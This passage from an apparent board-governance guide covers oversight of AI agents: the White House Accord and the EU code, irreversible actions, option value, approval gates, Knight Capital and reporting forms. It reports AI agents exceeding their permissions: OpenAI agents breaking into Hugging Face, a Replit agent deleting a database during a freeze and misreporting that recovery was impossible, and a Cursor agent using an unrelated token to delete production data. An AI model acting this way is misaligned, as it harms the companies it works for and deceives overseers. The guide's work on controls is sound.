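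The restriction was defensible for a study of how the agents behaved, since METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that they had exchanged. It was much less suitable for finding out why the warnings had no effect. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own report for that. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting the company's lawyers. A board committee that wanted an independent answer would have needed a review that began in May and covered staff as well as agents.

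### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses the administration's new name for AI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary document of a single page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including the four layers of controls and audits that each company promises to set up:

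1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls and monitoring.
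4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people responsible for these tasks, receives their reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

The board committee's main benefit is better information for directors. In many companies, a chief executive could combine the views of engineers and auditors into one reassuring board paper. Under the Accord, the committee hears from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors. If the control team reports no incidents but the external auditor finds that the team monitors only 20% of the agents' runs, the directors receive both facts and can tell that the team's report is weak evidence of safety.

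The clause on the committee does not define independence or specify how often the committee must receive reports or how soon it must hear about a serious incident. It also does not guarantee that the auditors can meet the committee without management present. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Two committees could therefore both receive a clean report after tests of very different difficulty.

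OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that was evidently not enough to stop the tests in early July. We can't tell whether better reports to the committee would have stopped them, because it remains unclear what its members knew.

### What the signatories have agreed since

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

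In this sequence, a company could hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An audit of any depth is unlikely to be finished by the end of January, so at its first meeting the committee may hear about plans and appointments but few findings.

An early meeting could still be worthwhile if the committee used it to decide what the auditor will examine. The review of the Hugging Face incident covered only the dates OpenAI chose. Directors who set the period and the questions themselves would have more reason to trust the auditor's findings.

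### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union has more detailed rules in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. The code uses "management body" to mean a company's board or boards, and distinguishes the people who supervise from the executives who manage.

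A company can meet the code's commitment on responsibilities by assigning oversight of how it manages serious risks to a specific committee of the supervising directors or to another suitable independent body. The company must also make someone responsible for assurance, which goes to the supervising directors or the independent body. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run the business activities that may create them. The Accord requires an internal team to check the controls, but the clause that creates the team does not specify whom its head may work for.

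| | White House Accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | An independent board committee | A committee of supervising directors, or another suitable independent body |
| Who reports to them | Control teams, and internal and external auditors | Whoever is responsible for assurance, with outside help where appropriate |
| Deadline for telling directors of an incident | None | None |
| Deadline for telling an authority | None | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
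| Legal force | Voluntary, with no consequences for a breach | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law |

The five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident one day after making the connection, so such a deadline would not have required it to act sooner. A company with poor monitoring can discover incidents late and still meet the deadline every time. Directors should therefore separately review how long the company takes to discover incidents, even where the law sets a reporting deadline.

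The code and the Accord also cover different companies. When the code came out, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code, and show its compliance another way.

### Whether separate reports help without enforcement

MercoPress reports that two Australian law professors criticised the Accord when the BBC asked them about it. Kimberlee Weatherall said that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson warned that self-regulation could produce only minimal safeguards. Both criticisms fit the Accord's text, which leaves the standards to the companies and sets no penalty for ignoring them.

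Other laws may give the promises some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised an independent audit but did not arrange one might find it harder to defend itself in such an investigation. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

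Company law could matter more to directors. In Delaware, an auditor's written warning to a board committee could count as a red flag, and the committee has agreed to make sure someone fixes the problem. The Accord may therefore increase the legal risk for directors who receive bad news and do nothing, although its text provides no penalty. A nervous committee might also respond by asking for fewer written reports.

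Directors gain more from separate reports when the reports draw on separate evidence. Suppose the control team catches 70% of serious problems, and the internal and external auditors each catch half of the problems that reach them undetected. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 7.5% of the problems. But if all three rely on the same log kept by the agent, they will all miss any action that the agent didn't record.

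The auditors' independence is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, yet those auditors work to common standards, and in many countries a public body inspects their work. The Accord creates no common standards or public inspection for AI auditors.

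Qualified evaluators may also be hard to find. The work requires access to unreleased models and people who understand how agents behave, and six large companies agreed to hire an auditor by the same date. The EU code normally requires independent outside evaluators for the most advanced models, but it exempts a company that began looking early and could not find qualified ones. This exemption is realistic, but it means a board may receive no outside assessment when a model is so new that few people know how to test it.

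Some of the checking needs little expertise in AI. An internal auditor who reports to the board committee can match a sample of an agent's actions against bank payments, sent emails or access records that the agent cannot edit. This check would have found the insurer's 25 unlogged refunds, though it would not reveal why an agent had behaved badly.

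## How can a board plan for actions that cannot be undone?

The board has to decide about actions that cannot be undone before an agent takes them, so it first needs to know which actions those are. If an auditor finds that the claims agent paid 25 refunds it never logged, the insurer can ask the customers for the money back. If the agent had sent 25 medical files to a journalist, an equally good audit could identify the files, but the insurer could not make them private again.

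### Four degrees of irreversibility

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much an action's effects would fade on their own and how much someone could deliberately reverse them. Four levels of reversibility are probably enough for a company.

| Degree | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The company can return to the earlier state quickly and cheaply | Deleted data with a working backup |
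| Repairable at a price | The company can make good most of the harm, but has to pay for it | A payment to the wrong person; months of work that staff must redo |
| Permanent | No amount of money brings back the earlier state | A published secret; a death or lasting injury |
| Fatal to the company | The company does not survive | A loss larger than its capital; the loss of a licence it needs |

An action's harm can be permanent without threatening the company's survival. A leaked price list stays public forever but may cost very little, and Boeing survived two crashes that killed 346 people. A trading loss is only money, but it can still put a company out of business.

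The same action can also become harder to undo over time. A bank may be able to recall a wrong payment after ten minutes, but probably not after the recipient has spent the money. Scale can also make actions harder to undo. Sharma's *From systems of record to systems of trust* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that renegotiates contracts so well that a critical supplier collapses. The company can't undo the collapse, even though it could have reversed any one of the price cuts that led to it.

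### What two deleted databases showed about recovery

In two recent incidents where data was deleted, the people affected could not tell whether it could be restored. Deletion seems like the easiest kind of action to undo, since a backup should make the data recoverable.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He recovered the data manually and later said that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

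The second incident affected PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential did not match. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the live customer database.

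The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest one Crane could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at car-rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested directly by a program could not be undone this way and appeared permanent. Railway recovered the database from off-site backups it kept for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored on 27 April, apparently in full. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

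For three days, nobody at PocketOS knew how serious its loss was. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway's support staff had apparently thought such losses were final. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's data loss 11 days before PocketOS's, an employee replied that deletions by this route were immediate and permanent. A board can't rely on the supplier's description or the agent's answer to learn whether its data could be recovered, so someone has to test this by restoring a backup.

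The backup also has to be out of reach of whatever destroyed the original. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, though no AI agent was involved. Copies in other Google data centres did not help. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup at another company.

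In October 2026, a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season, and its backup failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's claim that an AI agent deleted the files, but the broadcaster blames human error. The raw footage survived, so the production can repair the loss by editing the season again.

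### When it pays to wait

An irreversible action removes a choice that the company might want later. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value that choice, mostly for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry published on it the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest to explain the value of delaying an irreversible decision. An owner who preserves the forest today can still clear it next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but clearing it today can't be undone. Clearing it next year is worth 140 whatever the owner learns. Preserving it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. An owner who waits can therefore preserve a valuable forest or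 clear an ordinary one. The option value of waiting is how much more this is worth, on average, than the best decision the owner could commit to today.

The insurer can do the same calculation for the call recordings that its complaints agent deletes. Storing them costs £30,000 a year for two years, after which nobody will need them. There is a 10% chance that the regulator will investigate how the insurer handled those complaints, in which case the missing recordings would cost it £400,000. The regulator will announce its plans in a year. Compared with keeping the recordings for both years, the other choices are worth:

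- Delete now: £60,000 − (10% × £400,000) = £20,000
- Wait a year, and delete only if there is no investigation: 90% × £30,000 = £27,000

A manager who compared only deleting with keeping would delete the recordings. Waiting is better than both, and its option value is £7,000.

Waiting is worthwhile here only because the insurer will learn something from the regulator's announcement. Without the announcement, it would face the same 10% risk a year later, with only £30,000 left to save. It would then do best to keep the recordings, and would have given up £20,000 by waiting.

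Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. This assumption often doesn't hold for AI agents. If the insurer switched its claims agent off for a year, it would learn very little about the agent's mistakes. It would learn more by having the agent prepare payments for staff to check and send, and the agent still couldn't take the hard-to-reverse step of sending the money.

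Option value can also matter less than ordinary errors in the estimates. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than valuing the forests properly. The insurer's result is just as sensitive to its estimates. If the chance of an investigation were 5%, deleting now would be worth £40,000 and waiting £28,500.

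### When a check is worth its cost

An approval gate also makes a company wait, usually for minutes or hours, while someone finds out whether an action is safe. Suppose an AI agent proposes moving a company's customer database to a cheaper system. The move has a 98% chance of working, which would gain the company $100,000, and a 2% chance of destroying the data, which would cost it $10 million. On average, the company would lose money:

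(0.98 × $100,000) − (0.02 × $10,000,000) = −$102,000

An engineer can inspect the plan for $5,000. The inspection would stop 90% of the moves that were going to fail, and none of the good ones. The chance of disaster falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the move becomes worth making:

(0.98 × $100,000) − (0.002 × $10,000,000) − $5,000 = $73,000

If the company had a tested backup, a failed move might cost only $10,000. The inspection would then cost $5,000 to prevent an average loss of $180.

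| | A failure costs $10 million | A failure costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | −$102,000 | $97,800 |
| Inspection | $73,000 | $92,980 |

A check that raises no false alarms is generally worth its cost if that cost is less than the chance of failure multiplied by the share of failures the check stops and the loss from each failure. With a 2% chance of failure, this inspection is worth its cost when a failure would cost more than about $278,000.

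False alarms reduce the benefit, but not by much in this case. If the engineer also blocked 10% of the good moves, the average gain would fall by $9,800, to $63,200.

The 2% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because few companies have moved the same database hundreds of times. But the decision to inspect doesn't depend on it much. With $10 million at stake, the inspection is worth $5,000 even if only one move in 1,800 would fail.

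### Why an average gain can still ruin a company

If 1,000 companies each ordered an inspection before deciding whether to make the move, about 980 would gain $95,000 after paying the engineer, 18 would pay for an inspection that stops a bad move, and two would lose $10 million. The average gain would be $73,000, as before. That average is a reasonable guide for a large bank. But if each company had only $4 million of capital, the two with the $10 million losses would go bankrupt, and the other companies' gains wouldn't help them.

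The risk grows with repetition. A company that makes 100 such moves for its clients has about an 18% chance of at least one disaster, even though it inspects every plan. If the first disaster bankrupts the company, it can't make up the loss with later gains.

An exposure limit caps the loss from one action, or from one system in a given period. The company could move its database in parts and test each one before starting the next, so that a failure would cost at most $500,000. Assuming any fault would show up in the first part, a failure would not bankrupt the company, and the move would be worth $88,000 on average without the inspection and $92,000 with it.

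A limit also works when directors misjudge the risk. They may put the chance of a disaster at 0.01% when it is really 1%, but a working $500,000 limit still caps the loss at that amount. Like a reporting threshold, the limit has to apply to the total loss from each fault as well as to single actions. It must also be able to stop the system, which Knight Capital's limit could not do.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

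Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It used conventional software, not AI, but its failure is unusually well documented. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, staff moved the part that counted how many shares the old code had bought or sold, and nobody tested the old code again. After the move, it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

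In late July 2012, a Knight technician installed new software on only seven of the program's eight servers, and no one else checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old code, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began to send orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted share positions and lost more than $460 million getting rid of them.

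Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit it:

- From 8:01 a.m., nearly an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew evenly, they would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic stop.
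- The screen that staff used to monitor risk did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no procedure for incidents of this kind. Staff looked for the cause while the program went on trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. The old code then started on those servers as well.

Knight had automatic stops for some strategies in another part of the business. It also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

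The SEC fined Knight only $12 million, but the trading loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra reports that a group of investors saved Knight, which later merged with a competitor, Getco.

### The time it takes to detect, decide and stop

When a faulty system keeps running, the loss is roughly:

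loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw the large positions building up when the market opened, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes working out where they came from. With authority to disconnect the program first and investigate afterwards, staff could have saved most of the money.

If the insurer's claims agent can pay out £50,000 a minute, and staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault, 15 to decide what to do and five to stop the agent, the insurer could lose £2 million. The insurer can also use the formula in reverse, starting with the most it is willing to lose. To limit the loss to £500,000, it must either stop the agent within ten minutes of a fault or cap payments at £12,500 a minute. At weekends, when nobody may check the agent until Monday, it needs an automatic stop.

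Staff cannot interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the company has to slow down the action itself, as Railway did by making every deletion wait 48 hours. Even that delay may be too short over a weekend. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and an office that closes at 4 p.m. on Friday and opens at 9 a.m. on Monday is empty for 65 hours. A company with those hours needs either a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at home.

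### Five decisions for the board

Directors cannot set the controls for every agent, but they can make five decisions and leave management to apply them. The table shows what the insurer's board might decide.

| Decision | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions are barred? | No agent may delete call recordings or backups, or publish customers' data |
| Which actions need an approval gate? | Every flood claim, and any other payment above £5,000 |
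| What is the loss limit? | £500,000 from any one fault, with an automatic stop |
| Who may stop a system? | Any duty manager may stop it, but only the chief operating officer may restart it |
| What recovery has the company rehearsed? | Staff restore the claims database from an off-site backup twice a year |

*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Australian directors, suggests starting with "bright lines", things an agent must never do independently. A written rule isn't enough to enforce these limits. Lemkin's agent deleted data during a freeze, and Crane's had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. To prevent its agent from deleting recordings, the insurer should give it no password or token that allows deletion.

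Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* recommends human approval for actions that could be irreversible and have a material effect, including payments and deletions. Approving every payment would be excessive for an insurer whose agent decides 10,000 claims a month. If 2% of payments are wrong and a manager's £10 check catches 90% of the errors, the check pays for itself on payments above about £560, assuming the insurer never recovers the money. The insurer might still require approval only above £5,000 because its managers have limited time. Flood claims would justify a lower threshold, because the agent gets 20% of them wrong.

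Setting the loss limit is the decision that most clearly belongs to the board, because it depends on how much the company can afford to lose. American stockbrokers must have such a limit, since the rule Knight broke requires controls that prevent them from sending orders beyond a preset capital threshold.

Evans and colleagues advise that people without specialised technical knowledge should be able to stop an agent immediately, and that the company should test whether they can. They also recommend a back-up plan to keep serving customers. The person who stops a system should not have to prove that something is wrong, since the harm from an unnecessary half-hour stop can usually be repaired. Restarting a system deserves more care. OpenAI's agents, for example, began to break into Hugging Face four days after the company restarted its security tests. Sharma adds that a named executive must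 be accountable for the consequences of what an agent does.

A rehearsal should measure how long it takes to restore the data and how old the newest recovered record is. PocketOS might have learned from one that its usable backup was three months old. A backup cannot undo an injury or the publication of a secret, so for these a company can only rehearse limiting the damage, for instance by quickly cancelling stolen passwords and warning the people affected.

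### When approvals become routine

An approval gate works only if the approver pays attention. If 2% of requests are bad, a manager who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time, and may go for weeks before anything goes wrong. No published study appears to have measured how quickly people stop reading requests from AI agents, but software companies know the problem well. For years, Prisma, which makes database tools, warned users that a reset would destroy all their data and let them confirm by typing a single letter. It now argues that software should make it impossible to start the catastrophic action, rather than give a better warning. Prisma has an interest in this argument because it is promoting a new version built on the principle, but the PocketOS case supports it.

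An inattentive approver can be worse than none, because the company goes ahead with actions it would otherwise have refused. In the database example, the project is worth doing only if the inspection stops at least about 54% of the bad moves. If the engineer becomes less attentive and that share falls from 90% to 50%, the company loses an average of $7,000 per move.

The most obvious remedy is to send managers fewer approval requests. A manager who receives 200 a day and spends two minutes on each needs nearly seven hours to review them. If a higher threshold for approval cuts the number to 20, the reviews take 40 minutes. Losses from actions below the threshold then have to be small enough for the exposure limit to contain. The company can also insert a few requests that the manager should refuse and count how many the manager approves.

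Even a careful approver needs accurate information about the action. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If the agent had asked for permission to delete a test volume, a careful engineer might well have agreed. The request should therefore show facts taken directly from the system the action will change, such as the name of the database, when someone last used it and how many customers it serves.

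### When delay does the damage

Delay can also cause permanent harm. The OECD points out that a government that waits for better climate science may avoid wasting money it could never recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of that damage is also irreversible.

The insurer faces a smaller version of this problem when a family has to leave its flooded house on a Friday night and asks for £1,000 for a hotel. A gate that holds the payment until Monday protects the insurer from a modest loss but leaves the family with nowhere to stay. If 100 families ask over a weekend and 5% of the requests are fraudulent, the insurer loses £5,000 to fraud by paying them all immediately. The board could reasonably accept that loss and exempt emergency payments, up to a fixed total, from the rule on flood claims.

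Someone therefore has to decide, for each gate, what happens to a request if nobody answers it. A request to delete data should lapse, because the company can make it again tomorrow. A request to block a stolen card should go through, because the customer can unblock the card later, but money taken in the meantime may be lost. In both cases, the better default is easier to reverse.

Stopping a system isn't always safe. Knight's staff made its losses worse by removing the wrong software, and an insurer that halts its agent partway through a batch of payments may pay some customers twice when the agent restarts. Pulling over was the wrong response for the Cruise car because a pedestrian was underneath it. Management has to work out beforehand how to stop each system safely, and practise doing it.

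Evans and colleagues also warn that companies that adopt agents too slowly risk falling behind competitors. That risk is a weaker reason to remove a gate, because the harm is usually repairable. If the insurer introduces its claims agent three months late, it loses three months of savings but can use the time to test whether its backups work.

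## What should a board ask for in practice?

After deciding what its AI agents may do, a board still has to specify what facts it should receive, from whom and how often. Directors' institutes and regulators have published plenty of guidance on AI, most of it since 2024, but it is much more helpful on where data come from than on what reports leave out.

### What the main guidance covers

*AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), from Britain's Institute of Directors, is a set of checklists for companies of all sizes. One of its questions is "Where does this information come from?" The Institute wants directors to ask whether the company knows its suppliers' data sources, whether any data are synthetic, and whether AI-generated material appears in reports without attribution or review. Such a check might have caught an error in the guide itself, which dates Meta's decision to stop working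 with outside fact-checkers to 2024. Meta announced the decision in January 2025.

*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for American directors, recommends a policy on data provenance. The policy rests on the same three questions as the Data & Trust Alliance's standard, probably because the Alliance's staff helped write the guide. The guide's publisher, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), surveyed public-company boards in 2025 and received 211 responses. More than 62% set aside agenda time for AI, but only 21% had audited where their companies used it, so at least 41% were discussing AI without such an audit.

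Principle 10 of the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa* (2025) makes the board accountable for data, information and technology. Under the code, people must be able to oversee and override automated systems to a degree that matches the risk. The code applies to financial years that begin in or after January 2026, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *King V Report on Corporate Governance for South Africa*.

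The newest guidance is from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, which issued it on 7 October 2026. It covers all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The first expectations apply from October 2027 and the rest a year later. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each institution needs an inventory of its AI uses that names the people accountable for them.

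| Guidance | Sources of data | Missing information | Systems that act on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Institute of Directors | Document all sources, including suppliers' and synthetic data | Suggests that AI could look for gaps in board packs; does not ask what share of events a report covers | A tested way to pause or retire a system; silent on irreversible actions |
| NACD (US) | Record where data came from, how someone created them and whether the company may use them | A list of AI tools in use; silent on omissions from reports | Silent on agents that act without approval |
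| King V, Principle 10 (South Africa) | Quality requirements for data; silent on provenance | Silent | Human override, and tested plans for disaster recovery; silent on irreversible actions |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | The inventory records training data | Internal reporting of AI incidents | Autonomy counts in the risk assessment; a consultation on further guidance for agents follows in 2027 |

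Two other documents are broader. In 2024, the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, published a guide to AI governance that sets out eight elements, from clear responsibilities to monitoring and reporting. ISO/IEC 38507, a 2022 international standard, is for governing bodies of any kind, which remain accountable for the decisions they automate. Both are more useful for setting up oversight of AI than for judging a particular report.

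Experiments have found that language models are poor at noticing what is absent, so the British suggestion that AI could look for gaps in board packs is weak. *When risk gets lost in the noise*, by the Australian consultants Shackell and Williams (2026), offers a better suggestion, which is that directors who hear of no red flags should ask themselves whether they are satisfied, given what they know, that none exist. To answer, a director needs some idea of what the company's monitoring would have caught, so the report to the board should include that information.

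### Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code

Large listed companies in Britain also have to report publicly on their controls. The Financial Reporting Council, the regulator responsible for the UK Corporate Governance Code, revised the code in January 2024. Under Provision 29, the board's annual report should contain:

- a description of how the board monitored and reviewed the company's risk management and internal controls;
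- a declaration of whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date;
- a description of any that were not, with the action the company has taken or plans to take.

The provision applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose year ends in December will publish their first declarations in early 2027. Like the code's other provisions, it is "comply or explain", so a company may depart from it if it gives reasons. The code does not require an outside auditor to check the declaration.

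Each board decides which of its controls are material. The regulator's guidance gives AI as an example of a technology risk whose controls could be material. At the insurer, the approval gate on flood claims and the automatic stop at £500,000 probably are, but a rule about using AI to write advertisements would not be. To declare the gate effective, directors need evidence that managers refuse bad payments. Tests with planted bad requests are better evidence than the agent's log, which shows only that somebody pressed "approve".

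The board's declaration covers only the balance sheet date, so it can leave out failures from earlier in the year. If the gate let bad payments through from March to November and the insurer repaired it in December, the board could truthfully declare that it was effective on 31 December. Directors should therefore ask for a private list of every material control that failed during the year, including those since repaired.

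The South African code also covers financial, operational, reporting and compliance controls, but the Institute of Directors in South Africa recommends only that boards "consider" periodic assurance on them.

### A one-page statement for AI-mediated reports

None of these documents gives directors a cover form for a report. The example below is one possibility, filled in for the imaginary insurer's complaints agent. It assumes that the directors asked difficult questions in October and that staff then tested the classifier.

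| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Complaints closed by the AI agent, 1–31 October 2026, for the board meeting on 17 November |
| Main figure | The agent closed 94% of its 2,600 cases within two days |
| Sources and dates | The agent's case log and the telephone recordings, both copied on 2 November |
| AI's part | A classifier found the complaints, the agent answered them and closed the cases, and a language model drafted the report |
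| Coverage | 90% of calls; share of complaints not known |
| Known gaps | Weekend calls, letters and emails are missing. Staff listened to 2,000 recorded calls, chosen at random, and found 90 complaints, of which the classifier had missed 36. Of 200 customers with closed cases, 30 said that their problem remained |
| Changes of definition | None in October, but the classifier changed on 1 September. The old one marks 72 of the same 2,000 calls as complaints and the new one marks 60, so earlier figures are not comparable |
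| Who checked it | The head of customer service read the whole report. Internal audit matched 100 closed cases with the company's email server. Nobody outside the company has checked it |
| Irreversible action awaiting decision | Deleting the recordings of closed cases. Staff have paused all deletions, and management recommends waiting for the regulator's plans. The recordings stay unless the board decides otherwise |

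The statement changes what the main figure means. If 15% of customers with closed cases still have their problem, and slow cases are no more likely to be left unsolved than quick ones, the agent solved only about 80% of its cases within two days.

It also helps explain the fall in complaints that the board heard about in October. The old classifier marks 3.6% of the sample as complaints and the new one marks 3.0%, the same rates the insurer reported for August and September, so the change of software could account for the whole improvement. People who listened to the calls put the rate at 4.5%, well above the 3.5% target.

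The form should allow "not known" as an answer. A manager who has to enter a percentage for the coverage of complaints will enter one even if it is a guess, and a guess that looks like a measurement would be worse for the board than no figure. If the answer is "not known", the directors can ask what it would take to find out. Here it might take only a request to the weekend contractor for its recordings.

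A named manager should complete the statement. A language model could fill in the dates and sources, but if it also drafted the report, it may leave the same things out of "known gaps" that it left out of the report. Pantelides recommends that the executive who presents a paper be responsible for its contents, whatever software helped to write it.

The insurer's board could require a statement for any AI-mediated report on which it bases a decision, and for the regular reports on its most important agents. Requiring one for every paper would add 40 pages to a pack of 40 papers, and directors would likely skip them.

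### Who does what, and how often

The board should choose the questions on the form. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people a board oversees set the terms of that oversight. A manager who designed the insurer's statement might well leave out the line on known gaps.

Most of the remaining work belongs elsewhere. The table suggests a division for a company of the insurer's size.

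| Who | Task | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Set the barred actions, the loss limit and the questions on the statement | Yearly, and after a serious incident |
| Full board | Read the statement for each report on which it bases a decision | Every meeting |
| Audit or risk committee | Review the list of AI systems, the known gaps and internal audit's findings | Quarterly |
| Management | Complete the statements | With each report |
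| Management | Update the list of AI systems | Whenever a system or its model changes |
| Internal audit | Compare a sample of agents' actions with records the agents cannot edit | Quarterly |
| Internal audit | Choose a statement without warning and check every line | Twice a year |

Guidance differs on whether companies should create a separate AI committee. The UK Institute of Directors recommends an independent review committee of staff from across the company, with the power to pause or veto AI projects. Singapore's regulator doesn't expect firms to create a special committee and accepts existing structures if they work, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The Singaporean approach seems better for most companies, because an audit committee already meets the internal auditors and knows which managers tend to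 be optimistic. A separate committee makes more sense at a company that builds its own AI systems and has dozens of projects to review.

The King V code lets a board delegate these duties, but the board remains accountable for them. Computershare, which provides services to companies, advises in *King V practical application* that the delegation should be formal and documented, with clear reporting lines to the full board.

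Internal audit can do its part only if management does not control it. The Institute of Directors in South Africa recommends that the head of internal audit work independently of management and report on audit matters to the chair of the audit committee. If the head of customer service could choose which of the insurer's statements the auditors checked, customer service would know in advance what the surprise checks would cover.

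Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards may want monthly, or in some cases fortnightly, reports on AI initiatives because the technology changes quickly. That could suit an agent in its first few weeks. For one that has run steadily for a year, quarterly figures and a rule for reporting urgent news sooner would probably serve directors better.

### What should trigger an immediate report

The UK Institute of Directors tells boards to ask whether the company has thresholds and a route for escalating problems when an AI system becomes unreliable, but leaves the thresholds to each company. The insurer's management could have to tell the committee's chair within 24 hours if:

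- an agent takes a barred action or gets round a control, even if it does no harm;
- an AI system contributes to an injury, or sends confidential data outside the company;
- losses from one fault reach £250,000, half the board's limit;
- an agent's log and the outside records differ by more than an agreed amount;
- someone discovers that an earlier report to the board was materially wrong.

Management should also tell the chair before restarting a system it stopped for one of these reasons. Such a rule would at least have given OpenAI's directors a chance to question the restart of its security tests in July.

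The 24-hour deadline should run from discovery, and the first note can be half a page. It needs to give the dates of the event and the discovery, what the system did from the start of the incident until someone stopped it, and whether it is running now. It doesn't need to give a cause, because managers who think they have to explain an incident before reporting it will wait until they can, and the Cruise case showed how much can go wrong in a day.

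The chair then decides whether to call the other directors. If the chair gets such a note every week, either the thresholds are too low or the company should not be running the system.

### A version for a small company

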